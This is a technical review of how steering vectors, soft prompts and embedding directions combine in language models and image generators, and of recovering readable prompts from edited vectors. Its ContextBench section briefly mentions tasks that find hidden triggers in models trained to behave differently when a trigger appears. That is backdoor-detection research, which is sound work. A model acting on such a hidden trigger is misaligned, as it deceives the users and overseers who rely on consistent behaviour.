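Summed steering vectors scored 0.5% in a test by Radevski and colleagues, but this is weak evidence against additive composition because the setup was poor. They added every vector at layer 10 with a strength of 3, whatever the behaviour, although tuning the layer and strength separately matters a great deal for such vectors. The steered text scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the edit had evidently broken the model's output. They also give no scores for the individual vectors, so one can't tell whether the sum failed or the vectors never worked. Adding a fixed vector is also poorly suited to producing 70 to 90 words, which requires the model to keep track of how much it has written.

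LM-Steer makes a different kind of edit. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, change the output vectors with which the model scores each possible next word. They replace the output vector e of every word by

e' = e + εWe

W is a matrix learned from texts in the wanted style, and ε sets the strength and sign. If c is the final activation, the word's score changes from c · e to

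c · e + ε cᵀWe

Adding a fixed vector to c would raise or lower each word's score by the same amount in every context. With LM-Steer, the change also depends on c, so the same word's score can rise in one context and fall in another. In the smallest GPT-2, LM-Steer cut the chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52% to 13%.

Han and colleagues combine two styles by adding their matrices, as ε₁W₁ + ε₂W₂. For a given c, the changes in score then add exactly, as with other edits this late in the model. The styles can still interact as the model generates text, since each chosen word affects the activations for the next. Han and colleagues demonstrate the combination only for sentiment with toxicity, and note that the two influence each other because negative comments also tend to be more toxic.

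LM-Steer was a poor candidate for word counts and sentence counts. Han and colleagues describe it as limited to conditions related to wording, and Radevski and colleagues call it a poor fit for their constraints. There is a further problem with the baseline. To save memory, Radevski and colleagues write each matrix as a product of two thin ones, W = AB, and combine behaviours by adding the factors separately:

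(A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

The last two products belong to neither behaviour, and Han and colleagues' rule doesn't include them. For example, combining 2 × 3 and 1 × 5 should give 6 + 5 = 11, but adding the factors first gives (2 + 1) × (3 + 5) = 24. With three behaviours, adding the factors first produces six of these extra products alongside the three intended ones. The 13.4% therefore measures a different operation from the one Han and colleagues proposed, on a task their rule wasn't made for.

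Merging LoRA weights is a fairer comparison, because those weights were trained on the same data and with the same objective as the tokens. The merged weights matched side-by-side tokens on seen pairs, at 81.5%, but scored much lower than the tokens on unseen pairs.

### Adding soft prompts

Before steering tokens, researchers tried arithmetic on soft prompts, with one sequence of trained vectors for each task. Two separately trained soft prompts may differ mainly because their training started in different places. Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, therefore subtract the starting point:

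τ = P_tuned − P_start

They add the differences for two tasks to a starting prompt, scaled by a number λ between 0.1 and 1 that they choose on validation data:

P_new = P_start + λ(τ_a + τ_b)

Unlike side-by-side tokens, both tasks now occupy the same positions.

The first test was whether τ still works from a different random start. It did in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where scores on 13 tasks changed by at most 0.4 points. It also worked for most tasks in T5-base, a much smaller model, but accuracy at classifying questions by type fell from 95.5% to 26.5%. However, adding τ to a new start gives the old tuned prompt plus the difference between the two starts. If training moved the vectors much further than that difference, the difference is a minor disturbance, so the test is easy to pass and success doesn't show that τ is a meaningful direction.

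Belanec and colleagues then added the vectors for 55 pairs of tasks in T5-base. The model kept its performance on most tasks with two possible answers, but when the paired tasks were very different, it often lost performance on one or both. The paper highlights pairs that keep more than half of the single-task score on both tasks. This threshold is low because guessing between two answers is right about half the time, and 50% accuracy is already 54% of a single-task score of 93%.

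The sums were also tested on new tasks, where they gave little improvement over the better prompt alone. With no further training, the sum of two related prompts scored 71.5, against 70.4 for the better one, at deciding whether one scientific statement follows from another. It scored 79.2 against 79.5 on a similar task with everyday sentences, and 89.9 against 94.0 on one sentiment task. A follow-up, *Dynamic Task Vector Grouping for Efficient Multi-Task Prompt Tuning* (2025), uses the same kind of difference vector and tries to group source tasks so that unhelpful ones do less harm.

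In these experiments, each input belongs to one task, so a summed prompt only has to make the model perform the right task for each input. It never has to produce two behaviours in one answer, as "Spanish, in 10 to 50 words" would require.

### Preparing vectors for unfamiliar neighbours

Separately trained vectors can also combine without a trained connector. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train soft prompts of 256 vectors, each capturing what one specialist model learned about mathematics, code, science or following instructions. To make these prompts combine, they put unrelated text in front of each one half the time during training.

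They then place all four prompts in a row, with nothing in between. Across four tests, the model averaged 50.4 without a prompt, 65.4 with only the matching prompt for each test, and 67.8 with all four. Reversing the order changed no test by more than 1.1 points, whereas order mattered much more for single tokens. The four prompts combined fairly well even without the unrelated text in training, scoring 64.5 together.

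The prompts did interact. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.7 to 64.6, and adding the mathematics prompt then raised it to 68.4. Zhang and colleagues also tried training each new prompt with the earlier ones already in place, but this gave a lower final average of 65.2. Training a prompt alongside varied prompts apparently helps more than training it alongside particular ones. As with task prompt vectors, each test mainly needs one of the four skills, so these results are stronger evidence that the prompts don't severely disrupt each other than that one answer can show all four skills.

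Trained vectors can also go inside ordinary sentences. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes teaching models new words that users could combine freely with other words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained such words for seven properties in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using requests of the form "Give me a … answer". On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. Hewitt and colleagues report that requests joining two new words with "and", such as those for single-sentence and flattering answers, work "quite well", and better if training uses several sentence patterns. "And" may work better here than in Radevski and colleagues' test because it joins two adjectives in a normal sentence, rather than bare vectors after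 the question.

### Was the composition already there?

A model can largely learn to combine vectors placed in the prompt, at least in pairs. The steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues produced both behaviours in 62% of answers on unseen pairs when placed side by side, with no training in how to combine them. Adding a trained "and" token raised this to 77%. The "and" token was trained without the German token, so everything specific to German had to come from the German token and the frozen model.

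Triples scored only 33% side by side, but the order gap of 56 points suggests that the low score is partly due to position. No order can score below zero, so the best order must average at least 56% over all triples, seen and unseen. The tokens evidently contain enough information to work together in some orders. Order may matter because each token was trained in the last position, after the question, and only one token in a row of three can be last.

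The role of "and" is less clear. The ordinary word "and", with no training, produces more than half of the improvement on unseen triples and about 30% of it on pairs, so separating the tokens may itself help. The trained vector could also act as a general instruction to obey every constraint, which would improve compliance without combining anything. Putting it after the last token, or after written instructions, would test that. The vector lies far from every word in the vocabulary and from the other tokens, but this doesn't show what it does, because training started it at zero and pushed it away from them.

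My best guess is that these vectors combine so much better than sums of steering vectors because they stay close to language. The French token supports this, since it is still nearest to the word "French", with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Models learn from many examples to follow several written constraints, each at its own position, and tokens that resemble words can presumably be processed the same way. A sum can't, because it puts all the constraints at one position, where attention can't select them separately.

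Here the model's own layers combine the vectors, rather than addition, but the method needs only one extra vector for all combinations. It loses the adjustable strength of additive edits, because in these experiments a steering token, like a phrase, is either in the prompt or not. Nobody has shown that scaling a Spanish or friendly token by 0.3 does anything useful.

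## Do directions combine better in prompts for image generators?

Users of image generators often want the adjustable control that steering tokens lack. A prompt can ask for "an old man", but no phrase reliably picks a point a third of the way from "man" to "old man". Several research groups get this control by adding directions to the prompt's vectors. Their pictures show two edits working at once, but few of the groups have measured how well the edits combine.

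### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into one vector per token, and an image generator, which uses these vectors through attention. Common encoders are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and T5, a language model from Google. Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually over, say, 50 steps. The early steps determine the layout, and the later ones fill in the details.

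Image researchers call the encoder's output "text embeddings", but in this report's terms these vectors are activations at the encoder's last layer. In "an old man", the vector at "man" therefore contains information about "old". In CLIP each token attends only to earlier ones, so the vector at "man" contains no information about "old" in "man who is old". T5's encoder attends to both earlier and later tokens, so the vector at "man" can contain that information in either phrase.

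In the simplest design, each position in the picture takes a weighted sum over the tokens:

o = Σᵢ wᵢ V eᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q · K eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the vector of token i, q depends on the picture so far, and K and V are learned matrices. Two edits to the same token add exactly in the V part, since V(e + δ₁ + δ₂) = Ve + Vδ₁ + Vδ₂. But they also change the attention weights, so they can still interact. Newer generators such as Flux further process the token vectors in the same layers as the picture, which gives edits more chances to interact.

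### Ideal words

An early reason to expect additivity came from CLIP. In 2023, Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, proposed that the vector for a phrase such as "a green house" is roughly a base vector plus one vector for each attribute:

u(green, house) ≈ u₀ + u_green + u_house

The added vectors, called "ideal words", are computed by averaging. The base u₀ is the mean over all combinations of colour and object, and u_green is the mean over the green combinations minus u₀.

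Suppose each phrase had a single number instead of a vector, with 1 for "red car", 3 for "green car", 5 for "red house" and 11 for "green house". The base is 5. The green phrases average 7, so green adds 2, and the house phrases average 8, so house adds 3. The model predicts 10 for "green house" instead of 11. The missing 1 is a quarter of the interaction, which is 11 − 3 − 5 + 1 = 4.

Trager and colleagues also worked out when the model is exact. CLIP's probability for a caption, given an image with vector v, is proportional to exp(u · v). If u is a sum, this becomes a product:

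exp(u₀ · v) × exp(u_green · v) × exp(u_house · v)

The phrases are therefore exactly additive if and only if colour and object are independent in CLIP's predictions for a given image. This is often plausible, since one can usually tell the colour of a thing in a photo without knowing what it is. Even without this independence, the additive vectors give an image the same label as the originals if the most likely colour is the same whichever object one assumes, and the most likely object is the same whichever colour one assumes.

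Ideal words, which are vectors averaged over many phrases, combined better than separately encoded real words on two sets of photos. On MIT-States, a set of photos labelled with an object and its state, ideal words identified the right pair 11.5% of the time, compared with 10.0% for real words and 7.7% for full captions. The ideal words required only 360 vectors, while the captions required 28,175. On a set of shoe photos, full captions did best at 12.4%, followed by ideal words at 10.8% and real words at 8.4%.

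They then tried the sums in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. With the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green", presumably towards greenhouses. With the sum of ideal words, the generator drew green-coloured houses, because averaging over cars, bikes and other objects had removed most of that special meaning. The demonstration used a few pictures, and each sum replaced the vectors of the whole prompt at once.

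### Editing one subject's vector

AttrCtrl, a method from 2025, edits the vector of a single noun in CLIP's output. The simpler of its two versions encodes "an old person" and "a young person" and subtracts the vectors at "person":

Δe = e_person("an old person") − e_person("a young person")

It averages this difference over many pairs and adds the average, Δe, scaled by α, to the chosen subject's vector. Because only that vector changes, the prompt "a woman standing next to a man" can produce an older woman and a younger man.

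The simple version has side effects. A direction for the price of a vehicle also turned the car to face the other way. The second version therefore learns the direction through the generator. It takes a partly noised picture of a person and predicts the clean picture three times, with the prompts "person", "old person" and "young person". From these it builds a target:

target = x_person + α(x_old − x_young)

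If the three prompts give a pixel predicted brightnesses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the target at α = 2 is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. Training adjusts Δe until the generator, given "person" with αΔe added, produces the target. Training varies α at random between −5 and 5, so a single direction has to work at many strengths. The method needs no training photos, and most directions barely change after the first five steps.

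AttrCtrl's developers compared the two versions on Stable Diffusion XL, using 100 pictures for each attribute at each strength. Towards the positive end of an attribute, such as "old", both versions changed the attribute about equally well for the same overall change to the picture. Towards the negative end, the simple version could hardly express the attribute without altering much else in the picture.

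In a further experiment, the developers took one photo with its caption and learned a change to all the caption's token vectors that brought the generated picture closer to the photo. When they kept only the part of that change at one noun, such as "car" or "bird", mostly just that object changed. The part learned at "woman" also worked at "man", where it altered the lips, eyebrows and hair but left him a man.

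Large edits were less smooth. As the developers moved gradually from the original vectors to the learned ones, some pictures barely changed at first and then changed a lot within a short stretch. The space seems smooth near real prompts but not over long distances.

The developers tried reducing the influence of the word "old" itself with Prompt-to-Prompt, a method that adjusts how strongly the generator attends to a word. This allowed small variations around "old" but no gradual path from the original picture. They explain that the encoder has already copied the age into the vector at "man", so reducing attention to "old" doesn't remove it.

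To combine attributes, AttrCtrl adds their directions at the same noun. In its grids of faces, two attributes vary independently from −2 to 2, and most of the combinations look convincing. But the effects don't strictly add. With age turned up, a face had far fewer wrinkles when make-up was turned up than when it was turned down. This is probably an interaction, though a sensible one, since a young face has few wrinkles for make-up to hide. Edits to separate people also affect each other slightly. In an image of a woman and a man, making the woman older makes the man look a little older too. The generator also sometimes applies an attribute to the wrong subject, which is the binding problem described earlier.

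### Filtering the direction

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) look for cleaner directions using a sparse autoencoder trained on T5's output for 12 million prompts. The autoencoder represents each token vector with about 300 of its 65,536 features.

For a laughing direction, they encode "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and take each feature's highest value over the tokens of each prompt. They keep only the features that rise most, relative to their value in the first prompt. They repeat this for 100 pairs and extract the main direction that the results share. To edit a picture, they add the direction d to the features of one token and convert the result back:

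e' = D(S(e) + ωd)

S is the autoencoder's encoder, D is its decoder and ω is the edit strength. Because the decoder is linear, this is the same as converting e to features and back, then adding a fixed vector, ωDd. SAEdit therefore also uses ordinary addition, but it finds the direction differently. It also increases the strength during generation, so the edit has little effect while the layout forms.

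The tests used 63 generated pictures of people and 432 edits, such as adding a smile or making someone older, each at three to five strengths. To measure edit strength, Kamenetsky and colleagues used a model that answers questions about images to rate how well the picture matched the target prompt before and after the edit. The score (ΔVQA) is the increase in that rating. They measured how well the edits preserved the original picture with LPIPS, which compares two pictures using features from a neural network.

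SAEdit balanced making the edit and preserving the rest of the picture better than the other methods tested, which included AttrCtrl, Concept Sliders (which train a small set of extra weights for each attribute) and FluxSpace (which changes Flux's internal activations). In 390 pairwise comparisons, people preferred SAEdit overall to Concept Sliders 71% of the time and to FluxSpace 93% of the time. Most of its advantage over FluxSpace was in making the edit at all, since it won only 59% of the time on preserving the picture. These pairwise comparisons left out AttrCtrl because they covered only methods on Flux.

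Kamenetsky and colleagues show two grids of combined edits. One adds a smile and glasses to the same person, and the other makes a woman laugh and a man old. The edits look independent, but they report no measurements. Adding a beard to a woman, however, turned her into a man. They suspect that the autoencoder can't separate concepts that the generator associates with each other.

### Searching for a usable strength

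Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, return to plain difference in means. They have a language model write 100 pairs such as "a young person" and "an old person". They average the vectors at each attribute word, here "young" and "old", rather than at the noun, then subtract one mean from the other and scale the result to length 1. The pairs have to be balanced, because pairing young women with old men gives an age direction that also changes gender.

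A language model also chooses which tokens to edit. If the prompt contains a word for the attribute, it picks that word, and otherwise usually the subject. A search then finds the usable strengths for each prompt:

1. Generate pictures at a few evenly spaced strengths.
2. Measure how different neighbouring pictures look, using DreamSim, a measure trained on human judgements of similarity.
3. Move the strengths until the visual steps are about equal, and add new ones where a step is too large.
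4. Discard strengths at which the picture is too close to the original or too far from it.

This takes about 14 pictures and 26 seconds per prompt. Steering vectors in language models need similar tuning.

The table gives results on 198 prompts, covering changes to local details (such as age), the whole scene (such as season) and style. Lower is better in the last two columns. SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext are trained additions to models that edit existing pictures.

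| Method | Edit strength (ΔVQA) | Distance from original (DreamSim) | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, on Flux | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| The same, first token only | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| The same, all tokens | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| SAEdit | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| FluxSpace | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Concept Sliders, on Flux | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
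| SliderEdit | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Difference in means, on Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

A simple difference in means, which needs no training, matches Concept Sliders on Flux. Editing only the first token has little effect, while editing all of them makes the edit slightly stronger but changes much more of the picture.

The preservation score partly reflects a preset limit, because the search rejects pictures beyond a certain distance from the original (0.15 for local edits and 0.30 for the others). Qwen-Image-Edit first makes the full edit from a written instruction, and subtracting the direction then weakens it, so much of the 0.63 presumably comes from the instruction rather than the vector.

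The last column compares where along the slider the attribute changes with where the picture changes. With five steps, let pᵢ be step i's share of the change in the attribute and qᵢ its share of the visual change. The score is

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose the picture changes equally at each of five steps, but 60% of the attribute change happens in one step and 10% in each of the other four. The score is then ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, which is about the score for difference in means on Flux. Other patterns can give the same score, and noise in the ratings raises it, but none of these sliders changes the attribute very evenly.

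SAEdit does much worse here than in its own tests, where it beat Concept Sliders. The choice of edits explains part of this. Kamenetsky and colleagues tested changes to people, while the edits here include changes of style, which SAEdit barely makes, scoring 0.06. On local edits, SAEdit scores 0.32 at a distance of 0.09 and Concept Sliders scores 0.44 at 0.26, so SAEdit makes weaker edits but preserves more. Ekin and Gandelsman also had a language model write most of SAEdit's prompt pairs, because they found no clear guidelines for making them.

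The cosine similarity between their directions and SAEdit's was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore both add a smile, so perpendicular directions don't necessarily have different effects. Their tests changed only one attribute at a time, so it is unknown whether two of their directions combine.

### Learning a direction from one picture

*Attribute Token Arithmetic* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of generator, Infinity. It is autoregressive, meaning it predicts a picture piece by piece, here as 13 layers of increasing detail. A version of T5 encodes the prompt.

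Their method learns "fat" from a single picture of a fat cat and two prompts, "A cat on the ground" and "A fat cat on the ground". A small network produces one vector for each prompt. Each vector, when added to its prompt, has to make the frozen generator reproduce the picture. The first has to supply both the fatness and everything else particular to this cat. The second has to supply only the particulars, because its prompt already mentions the fatness. Subtracting them leaves the attribute:

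d_fat = d_general − d_specific

If fatness were (2, 0) and the particulars were (1, 3), the vectors with and without fatness would be (3, 3) and (1, 3), and their difference would be (2, 0), the vector for fatness. In one example, the direction learned from a cat also made a chair fatter.

The choice of token also matters. Yang and colleagues add the direction at "A", where "fat" would go. Adding it at "ground" didn't make the cat fatter, and learning it at "cat" turned the cat into a different one. SAEdit and AttrCtrl edit the noun without this problem, so no single token seems to be correct for all methods. A direction probably works best at the token where it was learned.

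This is the only one of the four studies that scored edits with two attributes. Yang and colleagues applied pairs of attributes to people and objects at three strengths. For comparison, they gave two instruction-following editors, Qwen-Image-Edit and VAREdit, prompts with the words "slightly", "moderately" and "extremely". They report most results as percentage gains over Concept Sliders. Converted back into scores, with edit strength first and preservation second (higher is better for both), these are:

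| Method | Slight | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute Token Arithmetic | 0.47 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.44 / 0.93 | 0.54 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.87 |
| VAREdit | 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.86 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.42 / 0.89 | 0.51 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.81 |

Added vectors made somewhat stronger two-attribute edits than written instructions and preserved the picture about equally well. In language models, by contrast, most combinations of steering vectors did worse than prompts. However, the compared image-editing methods used different generators, which affected the scores. When Yang and colleagues ran Concept Sliders on Infinity, its average strength rose from 0.50 to 0.53, against 0.57 for their own method, so nearly half of their lead over Concept Sliders came from the generator. They don't report scores for each attribute alone, so we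 can't tell how much of its effect each vector kept when combined.

They also tried the raw difference between the vectors for "A fat" and "A". On a benchmark where a model judges the pictures, the raw difference scored 5.05 for making the right change and 5.30 for leaving the other attribute alone, compared with 5.37 and 5.46 for the learned direction. Learned directions are better, as AttrCtrl also found, but not by much. The raw difference came from a single pair of prompts, so the result isn't evidence against averages over 100 pairs like those of Ekin and Gandelsman.

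The learned directions produced artifacts at high strengths. Colour changes often failed, as did edits for attributes that the generator does not represent, such as making a woman cat-like.

### Why these edits combine more readily

It isn't certain that directions combine better in image generators. The evidence for AttrCtrl and SAEdit is grids of selected pictures, and none of these studies measured the interaction by comparing four pictures made from the same noise, with neither edit, each edit alone, and both. But the grids are hard to reconcile with losses as large as those for pairs of writing styles in language models. Several things could explain such a difference.

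One possible explanation is that each edit applies to a different subject. This explanation has the best support, since an edit applied to only one noun changed mostly that object, and the choice of tokens strongly affected both the strength of the edit and how well the rest of the image was preserved. It explains why a laughing woman and an old man can appear in the same picture, but not why a smile and glasses combine when both edits are applied to a single token.

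An edit also leaves more of the picture intact if it starts after 10 of 50 generation steps or grows gradually, because the layout forms early. AttrCtrl and SAEdit both measure this improvement, but only for single edits.

The nature of visual attributes may matter more. A picture can show both glasses and a smile in full because they occupy different parts of a face, whereas conciseness and detailed explanation conflict because they affect the same sentences. This is a conjecture, since no study compared pairs of attributes that share a region with pairs that don't, but the case of make-up and wrinkles is consistent with it.

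The measures for images are probably more tolerant as well. People rarely mind a slightly different sofa in the background, but a small change to a number can make a text answer wrong. ΔVQA depends only on whether the picture matches the target, so the woman who became a man would probably still score well for "beard", and only the preservation measure would detect the problem. To test this, one could ask the same model about a list of attributes that should not have changed.

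Finally, the generator uses all the token vectors in parallel, and the image so far doesn't change the vectors it receives, even if the strength of the edit follows a schedule. A language model adds each new word to its own context, so a small early deviation can affect the rest of the answer. This explanation is also untested, and it can't be complete, because edits also seem to combine in Flux, which mixes the token vectors further, and in Infinity, which builds each layer of detail on the previous ones.

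Success with images doesn't carry over directly to text, for two reasons. Image edits change how a subject named in the prompt looks, whereas an instruction such as "be concise" applies to the whole answer and has no noun to attach to. Steering a language model also changes the activations that produce the next word, while in image generation, as Ekin and Gandelsman point out, the vectors only provide context for a separate generator.

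FLAN-T5, the text model from the gist-token experiments, could help separate these explanations. Its encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and a separate decoder attends to those vectors as it writes. One could give it a prompt asking for a story about a man, then add "old" and "cheerful" directions to the encoder's output vector for "man". If both traits appeared in the story as reliably as they do in pictures, the separation between encoder and generator would be the likely reason. If they didn't, visual attributes or lenient measures would be better explanations.

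## Can an edited vector be turned back into a readable prompt?

An edit can work well and still have no written form, because the shifted vectors usually match no token. Someone using an image generator can judge the edit by looking at the picture, but someone editing a chatbot prompt may also need the edited prompt as text.

### Why rounding erases an edit

The obvious remedy is rounding, which replaces each edited vector with the nearest token embedding. Suppose that the prompt is "write reply" and that the vocabulary has four words:

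write (6, 0), compose (9, 3), reply (0, 6), greet (3, 9)

If the friendly direction is (1, 1), a strength of 1 moves "write" to (7, 1) and "reply" to (1, 7). Each is now 1.4 from its original word and 2.8 from the next nearest. The model receives the shifted vectors and may well write something warmer, but the rounded prompt remains "write reply" at any strength up to 1.5. Beyond that, both words change at once and the prompt becomes "compose greet", an unnatural phrase, because rounding picks each word without regard to the others. Rounding therefore makes the prompt change abruptly even when the strength increases gradually.

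Realistic edits are probably too small to make a vector round to a different word. Kozlowski and colleagues' edit rotated the vector for "winter" by about 19 degrees. Rounding by cosine similarity could then return another token only if that token's similarity to "winter" was at least about 0.78, and few tokens other than spelling variants such as "Winter" are likely to be that close.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) found the same problem with steering vectors in three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. At each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary and picked the one whose activation was closest to the steered activation. This procedure recovers a prompt exactly from its unsteered activations. No token closely matched the steered activations, and the nearest tokens mostly reproduced the original prompt, even at high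 steering strengths. Given these reconstructed prompts, the models responded as if they had not been steered.

They also prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many activations, and a steered activation has essentially no chance of matching one of them. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and does not rule out a prompt that comes close.

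Most users don't need an exact match, though. In one of the experiments, putting many examples in the prompt eventually produced the same kind of answer as steering, even as the activations moved further from the steered ones. So there may be a readable prompt with the same effect, even if no prompt produces the same activations.

### When the nearest tokens spell something else

Rounding can also produce text that has nothing to do with what the vectors do. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed this with soft prompts for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large. They trained the vectors to solve a classification task while staying close to the embeddings of an unrelated text:

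loss = task error + γ × (squared distance to the text's embeddings) / L

L is the number of tokens, and γ = 0.01 is the weight on the distance. The experiment used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web. One soft prompt for rating film reviews rounded to a line of computer code.

The table compares these prompts with soft prompts trained without the distance term. "Overlap" is how closely the rounded tokens match the unrelated text.

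| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, near unrelated text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

Making a prompt spell out an irrelevant text lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Making it spell out a correct description of the task was no better, with an average relative loss of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. The loss was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. With only four tokens, though, it was hard to find a prompt that both matched the text and solved the task.

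Prompt vectors can make a model perform a task even when they round to unrelated text, because each token is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, and later layers can respond very differently to different points in that region. Khashabi and colleagues started training at the unrelated text and rewarded closeness to it, so their result shows that rounded text can be badly misleading, but not how often it misleads in ordinary use. Rounding an edit along a semantic direction usually causes a milder error, because the rounded text matches the original prompt and omits only the edit.

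*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) separates two requirements, that a prompt behave like its written form (faithfulness) and that people can understand that form (scrutability). Rounding an edited prompt gives scrutable text that isn't faithful to the edit. The paper argues that training must explicitly reward scrutability, since neither trained vectors nor automatically chosen tokens are readable by default.

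### Having a model describe the vectors

Later work shows that a language model can sometimes describe trained vectors that rounding makes unreadable, so the pessimistic conclusion applies only to rounding. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) copy the activations of a soft prompt into a second run of the same model, which is prompted to produce a description. The descriptions are often accurate, and more so when the soft prompt performs its task well.

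The method depends heavily on which layers one copies from and to. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 such combinations, and most give nonsense. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, therefore trained a copy of this model as a translator. They made soft prompts of 20 vectors each for 539 language tasks and trained the translator to produce each task's written instructions from the vectors. They then tested it on 96 other tasks.

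The researchers tested the translations by giving them to the original model as prompts. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the expected answer's wording appears in the same order. The answers scored about 0.70 with the soft prompts and 0.22 with the translations, so the translations kept roughly 32% of the performance. Ramati and colleagues' method kept 13%.

The 32% figure understates how well the translator works. On the training tasks, even the original human instructions scored only about 0.2, and on the test tasks the translations came close to the true instructions. Most of the gap therefore seems to exist because a soft prompt can do things that a short description can't, such as convey the exact answer format. Kongsomjit and colleagues also note that their training texts describe each task but not how to solve it.

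The translator still makes serious mistakes. It described a prompt for rating film reviews as one for spotting invitations and requests to retweet, in fluent English that gives no hint of the error. The researchers also sampled ten translations for each task and used the training examples to pick the best, which isn't possible without them.

Neither study translated vectors edited along a semantic direction. One could train a translator to do this on pairs of prompts, one shifted and one rewritten, whose outputs match, but making those pairs would already require a good way to rewrite prompts.

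### Searching for tokens with gradients

One can also search directly for tokens that have the desired effect, instead of translating an edited vector into text. The resulting prompt already consists of real tokens, so no translation step can alter its effect, but making it readable is difficult.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a simple method of this kind, called PEZ. It keeps a continuous vector for each position and repeats three steps:

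1. Round the vectors to the nearest tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the rounded tokens.
3. Apply that gradient to the unrounded vectors.

PEZ keeps the unrounded vectors between steps, so small gradient steps can add up to a change of token. Suppose that token A is at 0, token B is at 1, and each gradient step moves 0.2 towards B. A method that continues from the rounded point after every step goes from 0 to 0.2, back to 0, and never leaves A. PEZ goes to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and switches to B on the third step.

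On film reviews, GPT-2 Large scored 80.8% without a learned prompt, 88.1% with a PEZ prompt and 93.4% with a soft prompt. The PEZ prompt, which uses only readable tokens, therefore achieved a bit over half of the soft prompt's improvement. Unlike the soft prompt, it also worked in other models, raising one with 6.7 billion parameters from 58.7% to 72.4%. But the PEZ prompts weren't coherent English, even though Wen and colleagues included a small reward for fluency.

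For image generators, PEZ searches for a few tokens whose CLIP vector matches that of a picture. The resulting prompts mix real words with gibberish. For example, a picture of a campfire under the stars gave a prompt containing "milkyway" and "campfire". Wen and colleagues also concatenated the prompts learned from two unrelated pictures, painted horses on a beach and a sunset in a forest, and got a scene that combined them. They show this kind of composition only in examples.

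Another experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to recovering an edit. To shorten a long prompt, they searched for a few tokens whose encoded vector was close to the original prompt's. The same search could target an edited vector, though they didn't try this. One would encode a prompt, add a direction for friendliness, and look for tokens whose encoded vector is close to the result.

### ContextBench

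Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested whether such searches can produce fluent text. Their 715 tasks fall into three groups:

- Activate one of 205 features from sparse autoencoders as strongly as possible. The features include emojis, topics and writing styles.
- Rewrite one sentence in each of 500 short stories so that the model expects a different word later on.
- Find the trigger in each of ten models that someone has trained to behave differently when it appears.

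The main method is Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which uses gradients to propose single-token changes and keeps those that do best on

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log pᵢ

Here f(t) is how strongly the text t has the desired effect, pᵢ is the probability a language model gives the i-th token, n is the number of tokens, and λ sets the weight on fluency. Graham and colleagues add two variants. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o regularly suggests new candidates based on the current ones. In EPO-Inpainting, a second model keeps the tokens that contribute most to the effect and rewrites most of the others. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when no single-token change improves the text.

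The table shows how often each method activated a feature more strongly than standard EPO and than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o received example texts and a description of the feature. GCG is an older gradient search without a fluency term.

| Method | Beats standard EPO | Beats GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard EPO | – | 97.3% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 98.7% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 98.6% |
| GCG | 6.3% | 82.1% |
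| Strongest examples from a training corpus | 4.1% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | – |

Only texts with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability per token, so lower values usually mean more natural text. It closely tracked human fluency ratings for some of the texts, but the upper limit is generous because a value of 9 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 8,000.

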